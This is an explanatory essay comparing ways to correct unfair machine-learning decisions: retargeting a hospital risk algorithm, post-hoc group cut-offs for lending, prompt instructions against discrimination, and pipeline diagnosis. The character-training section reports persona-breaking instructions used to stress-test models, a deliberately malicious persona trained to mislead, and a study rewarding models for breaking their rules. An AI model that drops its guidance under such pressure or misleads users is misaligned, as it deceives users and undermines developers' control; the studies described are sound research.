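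These results are good evidence that putting the model's decisions into the training objective works better than fixing the weights in advance. They don't measure how much accuracy a lender would lose if it couldn't see an applicant's group, because Agarwal and colleagues let every method use the group as a feature to make the comparison fair. The reductions method itself needs the group only during training. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data, and is weakest for small groups. Corrections made during training can fail when another hospital uses the model.

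### When the score measures the wrong thing

A penalty can't help if the quantity a model is trained to predict is a poor stand-in for what people care about. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with unusual access to its inputs, its predictions and the quantity it was trained to predict.

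At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Around the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

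The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, for example, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to White patients', even though it predicted their costs accurately. A penalty for unequal errors would have corrected almost nothing, because it would have measured errors in predicting cost.

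Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that designers chose cost because it sums up many health needs in one number, appears in many data sets, and doesn't need cleaning.

To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

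| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training a model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new top group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the expense, so the change would be worse for a program meant only to save money.

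The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a future version. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show who would get care under the new target.

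The researchers describe their remedy as changing the data, because the label is a column in the records. It fits better as a change to the objective, because switching the label from cost to illness changes what the model is trained to predict. Relabeling a doubtful record would correct an error without changing that target.

Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement reposted by the AI Incident Database. It said that the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. In the study's data, doctors did correct for the algorithm, but only a little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them had been chosen.

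Two years later, members of the team published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organizations that use such tools. They report that, in their work, models with the wrong target were far more common than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. Emergency departments, for example, sort patients partly by the resources they are likely to use, although the aim is to find those who need immediate attention. Some clinics predict who will miss an appointment without separating people who choose not to come from people who can't get there. The team also advises against relying on hiding race from a model, because this doesn't remove the bias in a biased target, and knowing race may improve predictions when the target is good.

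Other researchers have since turned the lesson into routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a tool that could identify the least biased of the three targets using a sample of 1,024 patients. Practice has changed more slowly. According to a 2023 interview with Obermeyer in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, many of the algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias.

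This is the best evidence for changing the objective, because a new target removed most of a large, real bias without any fairness penalty. But someone first had to notice that cost was the wrong target, and a better one had to exist in the records. Even a count of chronic conditions misses people who never see a doctor. The invented lender can't use this remedy because it already predicts the outcome it cares about, repayment.

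### Training a model on a written character

Data sets don't come with labels for whether a chatbot is honest or kind, so developers usually rely on judges' preferences. These preferences reflect the judges' own tastes, and training on them can miss faults the judges don't notice, such as prejudice against a dialect. Developers can instead describe the character they want in a document, often called a constitution, and produce the rewards from that text. Companies have trained models this way for some time without publishing the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*.

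"Open Character Training" trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 characters. Each character has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The other characters include a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that is deliberately malicious.

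The first stage of training, which they call distillation, turns the constitution into preferences. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without seeing the constitution. Each pair of answers becomes a comparison in which the larger model's answer wins, so no judge has to choose. The small model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization, whose loss for one pair is

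−log σ(β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))]).

Here c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to that shift. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1 and added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so their objective is again a loss plus a penalty.

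The second stage changes the data. The newly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as letters to its earlier self and encyclopedia-style biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on this material with ordinary next-token prediction, hoping to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the characters held by collecting answers to 500 ordinary prompts, then adding instructions meant to break the character, eight in all, such as telling the model to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer, and they measured robustness by its accuracy.

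They compared four ways of producing a character: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering (editing the model's activations to push it toward the character), distillation alone, and the full method. System prompts were especially brittle, and the models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. Averaged across the models, the full method was the most robust, ahead of distillation alone.

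In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The plain first answer tended to make the trained model drop its character. The researchers also had GLM 4.5 Air judge which of two answers was more coherent. The recognition scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. The maximum score is 1.

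| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognized in the follow-up, distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognized in the follow-up, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full method judged more coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Full method judged more coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| Full method judged more coherent than distillation alone | 77% | 75% | 88% |

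Steered models sometimes exaggerated a character until the text stopped making sense. The researchers also had to tune the steering strength by hand, and the settings for the three models ranged from 0.7 to 525.

Training also affected traits that the constitutions didn't mention. Maiya and colleagues let the models choose which of two traits to display, over thousands of pairings. After training, the models were less likely to choose traits opposed to their character, although the constitutions described only what was wanted. The three models also ranked about 150 traits more similarly after training on the loving constitution, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

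The researchers found little effect on general ability, except with the malicious character, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. Its score on a test of commonsense language understanding rose by more than 10 points.

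The comparison supports training over prompting, at least for small models facing users who try to talk them out of a character. It is weaker evidence for changing the objective specifically. Distillation changes what training rewards, but the full method improved on distillation by adding new training text, so the strongest version changes both the objective and the data. GLM 4.5 Air both supplied the winning answers and judged coherence, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. They also measured how the models spoke more than what they were willing to do. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused, and so did the versions with different characters, each in its own style. Few people would call a model well behaved if it stayed sarcastic after a user asked it to stop, even though its character is robust.

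Later work has used the approach for traits with more practical consequences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models this way to avoid risks, in the hope that cautious AI agents would be more willing to make deals with people. The training had only minor effects on most other measures, including power-seeking, but the Gemma model improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of training.

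If a model becomes what its training rewards, then later training that rewards something else must change it again. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow a constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for breaking its rules. The models learned to break the rules, although some effects of the earlier training survived.

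## The argument for adjusting a finished model

People who favor adjusting the finished model want training to focus only on predicting as accurately as possible, and would settle everything else afterward. On this view, a credit score is information about an applicant, and an approval is a decision the lender makes using that information. A lender that dislikes its pattern of approvals can change its approval rule without making the scores less accurate.

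A lender can change a cut-off in minutes and restore the old one the same day if the change turns out badly. A lender that bought its model from a vendor can do this without seeing the training data. If a regulator later prefers a different measure of fairness, the lender can work out new cut-offs from the scores it already has, while a model trained to satisfy the old measure might need retraining.

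### Separate cut-offs for each group

Hardt and colleagues worked out the standard method. They take whatever score the existing training produces and calculate each group's true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. The lender then chooses one cut-off for group A, t_A, and another for group B, t_B, and approves applicants whose score R is above the cut-off for their group. For equal opportunity, the two cut-offs have to satisfy

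P(R > t_A | A, Y = 1) = P(R > t_B | B, Y = 1).

Among the pairs that do, the lender chooses the most profitable one. The calculation needs only summary statistics about scores, groups and outcomes.

The invented lender approves only its high band, which gives true positive rates of 67.2% for group A and 36% for group B. To bring B up to 67.2%, it has to approve 336 of the group's 500 reliable borrowers. It already approves 180, so the other 156 must come from B's middle band, which contains 240 of them. The lender therefore approves 65% of that band, or 260 people. Of these, 156 repay and 104 default, a net loss of 312 − 156 = 156 units, so profit falls from 420 to 264.

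Everyone in the band has the same score, so the lender has to choose the 260 at random. With a finer score, the lender wouldn't need to choose randomly, because two fixed cut-offs are enough for equal opportunity when scores vary continuously.

Separate cut-offs cost the lender far less profit than the best it could do without seeing the group. If it kept everyone it had already approved, a lender that couldn't see the group had to give up its whole profit to narrow the gap to 10 points. With separate cut-offs, the lender reaches the same gap and keeps a profit of 314, because it makes extra loans only to the group whose rate it wants to raise.

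But 264 is not the highest profit the lender can earn with equal true positive rates.

| Rule | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | True positive rates (A, B) | False positive rates (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | High band | High band | 67.2%, 36% | 15.2%, 4% | 420 |
| Equal opportunity, keeping all current approvals | High band | High band and 65% of middle | 67.2%, 67.2% | 15.2%, 24.8% | 264 |
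| Equal opportunity, highest profit | 54% of high band | High band | 36%, 36% | 8.1%, 4% | 281 |
| Equalized odds, highest profit | 68% of high band | High band and 19% of middle | 45.3%, 45.3% | 10.2%, 10.2% | 276 |

Raising B's rate by one point requires approving five additional reliable borrowers from the middle band, which costs 1 unit each, or 5 units in total, including the defaults that come with them. Lowering A's rate by one point costs about 4.5 units. The most profitable way to equalize the rates is therefore to turn away 232 of group A's best customers and lend nothing more to group B. As with a penalty in training, someone has to rule this out by protecting current approvals.

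Equalized odds requires further changes, because the extra loans to group B also push its false positive rate above A's. The most profitable solution uses a lottery in each group, approving only about two-thirds of A's high band and adding about a fifth of B's middle band.

The method preserves more of the lender's profit with real scores. Using the American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues found that a lender applying a single cut-off to everyone would earn 99.3% of the highest possible profit. It would earn 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The invented lender keeps only 63% of its profit under the rule that protects current approvals. One reason is that all of its extra borrowers come from a band that loses 0.6 units per loan, whereas with a finely graded score the first extra borrowers are just below the cut-off and nearly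 break even.

The lender bears this cost, and Hardt and colleagues count that as an advantage. If a model predicts poorly for a small group, a profit-seeking lender with no fairness rule may neglect the group. Under equal opportunity, poor prediction costs the lender money, so the lender has a reason to collect better data. Hardt and colleagues also advise adjusting the cut-offs only when it is no longer possible to find better features or collect more data.

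A theorem also supports the method. It assumes that the score is the best possible estimate of the probability of repayment given the applicant's features and group. The features then add no information about repayment beyond the score, and no fair decision rule, however it was trained, can beat the best fair rule that uses only score and group. If the score is only close to the best estimate, the adjusted decisions are still close to the best possible. Experiments are needed to determine whether real scores are good enough.

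### Eleven thousand models

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on this method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors had spoiled many of the comparisons. (Hardt is one of the inventors of the method under test.)

One error was to compare methods that left different amounts of unfairness. Researchers usually set separate cut-offs for each group to make error rates exactly equal, while methods that work on the data or the objective only brought the rates closer together. A method that leaves a gap of 5 percentage points will often look more accurate than one that leaves none, simply because its task is easier. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a procedure that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points also removed the need to decide some cases at random.

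The other error is to compare methods that use different underlying models. If a new fairness method uses a strong model and the cut-offs are applied to a weak one, the new method may perform better because its model predicts better.

The researchers' solution is a step they call unprocessing, in which they take a model trained to be fair and choose new cut-offs for each group to maximize accuracy, regardless of fairness. This recovers the most accurate decisions that the model's scores allow. They can then compare two models on accuracy alone, choose the more accurate one, and adjust its cut-offs to whatever gap between groups they want to permit.

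Cruz and Hardt combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods. Two methods change the data and three change training, including both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method. With the four unmodified models, this made 20 combinations. They trained each combination 50 times with different settings, giving 1,000 models for each of 11 evaluation tasks, or 11,000 in total.

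Five of the tasks used American census surveys to predict income, employment, public health coverage, commuting time or whether someone had moved. These tasks divided people into four racial groups. Five more repeated the predictions with only the two largest groups. The last used a medical survey to predict who would use health services heavily. The data sets ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million records.

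For each task, the researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models on one set of held-out records and picked the most accurate. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs to meet a range of limits on the gap between groups, in steps of one percentage point, and tested the results on records they had not yet used. They measured the gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, so the target was equalized odds.

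In all 11 tasks, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within statistical uncertainty. Methods that change the data generally lost the most accuracy for a given gain in fairness, while the better training methods came closer to the adjusted model. One of these, the reductions method, took 10 to 100 times as long as training an ordinary model, whereas finding the cut-offs usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

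Fairness methods in training may still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, they produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt reason that the methods must have produced better scores in those cases, perhaps because they used more computing power. A developer who takes their advice would look for the best scores from any training method, and then set the cut-offs.

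This is the strongest evidence for adjusting a finished model in decisions about people. But all of it comes from tabular data, where standard methods probably produce scores close to the best possible. The study did not cover images or text, which may be different. The medical data set was also much smaller than the census ones, and the uncertainty in its results could have hidden a modest advantage for another method.

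The *ABCFair* benchmark (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on the census data, including Cruz and Hardt's separate cut-offs. In the task on public health coverage, only two methods, separate cut-offs and reductions, met a strict limit on differences in approval rates between groups defined by combinations of sex, age and race. Separate cut-offs gave 78.3% accuracy and reductions gave 72.3%, compared with 78.8% for a model with no correction.

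When Defrance and colleagues judged the methods on scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, separate cut-offs did badly. The uncorrected model ranked a positive case above a negative one 81.2% of the time, compared with less than 70% for the cut-offs. One method that works during training did no worse than the uncorrected model. Separate cut-offs produce decisions, so they are little help to a doctor or loan officer who wants to see a fair score before deciding.

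### When the score has lost the information

Changing the cut-off cannot fix every fault. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which correcting a model afterward fails completely, even though a fair and accurate model exists. Nathan Srebro, who helped invent the original method, co-wrote the paper.

In the main example, half of all applicants repay. The lender knows each applicant's group and one other feature, such as whether the applicant has a steady job. Group membership correctly predicts repayment 95% of the time and job status does so 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, the two features are unrelated. A model designed to minimize mistakes when giving only yes-or-no answers will use only the group. It approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and is wrong 5% of the time.

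Someone correcting this model afterward has only its answer and the applicant's group, which carry the same information here. The only way to equalize the error rates is to give everyone the same chance of approval, which makes half the decisions wrong. A model that based its decisions on the job would have satisfied equalized odds with 10% of its decisions wrong. But the finished model doesn't use the job, so nobody can recover that information from its answers.

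The correction would have worked if the model had produced a probability, because people with and without a steady job would have had different scores within each group. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which the correction fails in the same way even though the model estimates probabilities. That model has to be so simple that it can use only one feature, and it again uses group membership.

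"Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors" concludes that fairness generally has to be part of training. Even so, the procedure it recommends trains the model under a fairness constraint on half the data, then uses the other half to correct the finished model for any remaining unfairness.

Cruz and Hardt acknowledge these examples but say they found nothing like them among their 11,000 models. The two results are compatible. Cut-offs work well when a flexible model has learned detailed scores from plenty of data, and may fail when the model is crude or outputs only its final decision. A bank that buys a system from a vendor should ask for the scores, since receiving only "approve" or "decline" may leave it with nothing to correct.

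### Knowing the group, and using it

Separate cut-offs require the lender to know which group each applicant belongs to. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the original method assumes this information is correct for everyone in the data. Reweighing and the reductions method need it only while the model is being built, but cut-offs need it again for every decision. Defrance and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. Many lenders don't record an applicant's race, and applicants may not want to give it.

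The legal objection is more fundamental. Two people with the same score can get different answers solely because they belong to different groups. In the lender's middle band, 65% of applicants from group B get a loan and nobody from group A does, although both groups repay 60% of the time. To a rejected applicant from group A, that looks like what discrimination law exists to prevent.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) accept that the law may prohibit separate cut-offs for each group, but their results weaken this objection as a reason to change the training data or objective instead. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule with the best possible balance of fairness and benefit to the decision maker amounts to a separate cut-off for each group, whether developers changed the data, the objective or the finished model. The theorem assumes that decisions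 may depend on group membership. It covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't extend to equalized odds, which combines two.

They also show how a model can arrive at separate cut-offs without being told anyone's group. Using census records, they trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year while reducing the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. Once the difference was down to 5 percentage points, the model was in effect applying a lower cut-off to one group and a higher one to the other, apparently by using features correlated with group membership. These cut-offs were blurrier than explicit ones, and the model was less accurate than the best explicit rule.

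Wilms and Heitz ask whether a court that considers separate cut-offs discriminatory should also object to a trained model that behaves the same way. A lender might still have good legal reasons to prefer the trained model, because the law may treat an explicit rule about race differently from a pattern in a model's behavior. But the lender would then be choosing where to intervene based on how a court would view it, and applicants may be treated much the same either way. Explicit cut-offs at least let people see the different treatment and argue about it.

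### Training on privacy-protected data

A 2026 benchmark tested the layers under harder conditions. Hospitals and banks often can't share their records, so some release synthetic data, which consists of artificial records with similar statistical patterns. Differential privacy adds random noise to the process to protect the people in the original data. It guarantees that changing any one person's record makes no result more than e^ε times as likely, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.05, that factor is about 1.05. The noise also distorts the data and can widen the gaps between groups.

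Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested which fairness corrections still work on models trained on such data. They compared three corrections to the data, two to training and three to finished decisions, using three real data sets on income and reoffending and one artificial one, each with about 5,000 to 48,000 records. They tried the corrections with three kinds of model and 12 levels of privacy, from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20, and repeated each experiment 20 times with different random choices. They measured all results on real records.

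Two of the three corrections to finished decisions were the most reliable. One, a version of Hardt and colleagues' method, changes some decisions at random, with calculated probabilities. The other reverses decisions close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain, when doing so favors the disadvantaged group. The third, which also tries to keep the scores accurate as probabilities, gave mixed results.

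Reweighing reduced gaps steadily but usually lowered accuracy somewhat. The reductions method kept accuracy close to that of an uncorrected model trained on the same data, but narrowed the gaps less.

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined accuracy and fairness into one score, the distance from a perfect model with no fairness gap. They also calculated the score with another common measure of predictive performance in place of accuracy. In 11,088 matched comparisons, the better of the two reliable corrections to finished decisions beat the best correction to the data 72.8% of the time and the best correction to training 79.2% of the time. The average advantages were small, about 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale where 0 is perfect.

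The researchers argue that the other methods do worse because they have to learn a fair pattern from distorted records, while a correction to the decisions can use whatever predictive information remains. The researchers also gave the corrections an advantage by tuning them on real records that they had set aside. When they used privacy-protected records for this step too, the same two methods still came out ahead. More careful tuning of the training methods didn't change the ranking either.

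The ranking depends on how fairness is measured. Across all the corrections, the gap between groups shrank by an average of 12 percentage points for true positive rates and 9 for approval rates, but grew by 2 for overall accuracy. The comparison also uses the best method at each stage, identified from the results, which a developer couldn't know in advance. And when the researchers generated the synthetic data with a different program, the models remained much less accurate than models trained on real data, whatever correction was applied. As in Woodworth and colleagues' examples, a cut-off can't restore information that the noise has destroyed.

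### Instructions in place of cut-offs

A chatbot has no single score to compare with a cut-off. The nearest equivalent for most operators is the system prompt. A language model writes by estimating, again and again, the probability of each possible next token given all the text so far:

P(next token | system prompt, conversation so far; θ).

The operator's software puts the system prompt at the start of the text the model continues, marked off from the user's messages. The weights θ stay the same, but the output probabilities change because the text now begins with, for example, an instruction to point out users' mistakes. Developers also fine-tune models to follow instructions in the system prompt, often over conflicting requests from the user. How well a system prompt works therefore depends on how well earlier training has prepared the model to follow it.

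Prompts have the same practical advantages as cut-offs. An operator who rents access to a model and can't change its weights can write an instruction in minutes, test it and delete it if it fails. Activation editing also leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that rent out their models rarely give.

The important difference is that nobody can calculate what a prompt will do. The lender can calculate from its records that approving 65% of a band will equalize two rates, at least until its population changes. An operator who writes "treat all applicants fairly" in a prompt has to measure the effect by experiment.

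### A sentence against discrimination

An early experiment of this kind gave encouraging results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to help write 70 scenarios in which someone has to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or offer a job. In each scenario, a yes was good for that person.

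They then filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 questions. Within a scenario, nothing else about the person changed. Human raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

For every question, the researchers recorded p, the model's probability of answering yes, and converted it to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is its average log odds minus those for a 60-year-old white man. If the model would say yes to the white man half the time, a score of +1 means it would say yes to someone in the group 73% of the time.

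Without special instructions, the model favored women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and was less favorable to people over 60. The racial differences were smaller when the researchers suggested race and gender through a name instead of stating them. The pattern persisted when they rewrote the questions in other styles, although emotional language made the differences larger.

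The researchers then added short instructions to the end of the questions. Like a system prompt, these changed only the text the model received. In some versions, the researchers told the model that discrimination was illegal. In others, they said that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk, and asked it to decide as if it had never seen them. In others still, they asked it to think aloud about avoiding bias before it answered.

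Several of these instructions brought the scores close to zero. With two of the best, the average score was about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance of a yes to only about 54%. The model's decisions otherwise stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.92 between those before and after. The correlation matters because a model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer.

This is an impressive result for a correction only a few sentences long, but the test was simple. The model read one paragraph about each person, with no résumé, medical record or long conversation, and later researchers found that similar instructions can fail in more realistic settings. The scenarios also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions became better as well as more even. Tamkin and colleagues say that good results on their test aren't enough to justify using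 a model for high-stakes decisions.

The instructions also solve a different problem from the lender's. They are meant to make the model treat people with identical files identically, which the invented lender already does. The lender would get a perfect score of zero on this test and still have its gap in true positive rates. Closing that gap requires taking group membership into account, which the best instructions ruled out.

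Tamkin and colleagues could only guess why Claude 2.0 had these preferences. The people who rated its answers during training may have had similar preferences, or training meant to counter racism and sexism may have generalized too broadly. The researchers thought the cause would be hard to determine, partly because training large models to separate the possible explanations is expensive. The instructions reduced the differences even though the cause was unknown.

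## The argument for finding the source of the fault first

A correction can work even when nobody knows what caused the fault, as the instructions to Claude 2.0 did. But corrections at each layer worked best on faults that suited that layer. Changing the target helped in the hospital case because the target was wrong, and separate cut-offs did well on census data because the scores were already good. Some researchers conclude that no layer is best in general, and that developers should find out where a fault enters before they choose a correction.

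Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue for finding the source of the fault first in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*. They call this the pipeline-aware approach. The pipeline is the series of choices behind a model, from defining the problem and collecting data to deciding how people will use the predictions. When a model treats groups unequally, a team following this approach lists the choices that could have caused it, tries alternatives and measures again. The usual practice is to pick a fairness measure and force the model to satisfy it, which they believe treats the symptom rather than the cause.

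### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how to divide a gap in error rates precisely into three parts. If the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of records, every applicant would have a majority prediction across those models. Every applicant also has a best possible prediction given their features.

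Noise is the error that remains even in the best possible prediction, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. Bias, which here is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error that arises when the majority prediction differs from the best one. Variance is the error that arises when single models stray from the majority because of the records they happened to see. (Where the majority is wrong, straying from it helps, so variance counts as negative there.) The expected error for group A is N_A + B_A + V_A, and the gap between the groups is

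|(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|.

Each part has its own remedy.

| Part that differs between groups | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit one group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The data has too few records from one group, or that group is more varied | More examples |
| Noise | The features say less about the outcome in one group | Better measurements |

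Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap between them without new information, unless it predicts worse than it could for at least one group. Most fairness methods accept these worse predictions. The researchers think this makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

The invented lender's gap is all noise in this sense. The lender's estimates for each band are already right for both groups, so neither a more flexible model nor more records would change them. Suppose the lender starts asking about rent payments, and the answers split each group's middle band into two halves, one that repays 90% of the time and one that repays 30%. It can then approve 200 more people from group B and 150 more from group A. B's true positive rate rises from 36% to 72% and A's from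 67.2% to 87.3%, which halves the gap to 15.3 points. Profit rises from 420 to 630, whereas the lender's other ways of narrowing the gap all reduced profit. The example is optimistic, since a question that useful may not exist.

A fault can have more than one source. Chen and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between these rates by 40%, but the researchers estimated that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. They then looked for the groups with the widest gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, so more detailed job categories might help. Another model, which predicted book ratings from the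 text of reviews, made larger errors for books by women. The researchers think that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove that gap entirely.

Variance is easy to overlook because a developer usually trains and keeps one model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation, reports that predictions for some people differ so much between models trained on different samples that the decisions are effectively arbitrary. Adding a fairness penalty wouldn't reveal this variance.

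The division also treats the recorded outcome as correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out historical bias in the labels. Applying it to the hospital algorithm would have broken down the errors in predicting cost without revealing that cost was the wrong target.

### When more records help and when they hurt

The advice to collect more examples assumes that the new ones come from the same population as the old. Hospitals have often used up the suitable records they have, so they borrow from other hospitals. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested what happens then. (Irene Chen is also the first author of the 2018 paper.)

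The researchers used records from 12 American hospitals in eICU, a database of intensive-care patients, and treated each hospital as a separate data source. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients, then added 1,000 more from another hospital, or from the same hospital as a control. They measured the change in accuracy for Black patients, White patients and patients recorded as "Other". They also ran the experiment on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, using its emergency, elective and urgent admissions as the sources.

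Adding data sometimes raised accuracy for one group of patients and lowered it for another. At one hospital, adding records from any source raised accuracy for Black and White patients but nearly always lowered it for the "Other" group. At another, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black and "Other" patients. This could happen even when the added records came from the same hospital.

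The researchers tried three rules for choosing a source of added data: take the one with the highest share of patients from the group, the one with the most such patients, or the one whose patients are most similar. With their main model, none of these reliably predicted an improvement. The difference between the model's average prediction for a group and the group's actual rate was a better guide. Adding data that reduced this difference tended to raise accuracy. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because the difference can never be larger than the error rate. To calculate the difference, a hospital needs outcomes for its own patients.

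Tan and colleagues compared these additions with calibration, which adjusts a trained model's scores so that, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the most helpful, the middling or the most harmful source.

| Added source | Black, data only | Black, with calibration | Other, data only | Other, with calibration | White, data only | White, with calibration |
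|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The researchers conclude that combining the two is generally best and also improves the worst cases. Their averages support the claim about worst cases only for White patients. For the "Other" group, calibration increased a loss of 3.4 points to 13. This may be because they fitted the calibration on only 200 patients, few of whom would have belonged to a small group. They also argue that choosing good data matters more than calibrating, but they compare the best source without calibration to the worst source with it, which favors the data. The experiment is strong evidence against adding records blindly, but it doesn't establish that hospitals should prefer to intervene on the data.

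### Tracing a fault in a language model

Developers can look for the source of a language model's fault by comparing copies saved at different stages of training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this for arbitrary choices, using 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted a model as biased on a request if it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 tries. They called the bias deep if the model mostly kept giving that answer when they placed the request in everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't. One version of the open model Olmo 3 chose the monarch in every try and in 93% of the scenarios. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of tries but only 13% of the scenarios.

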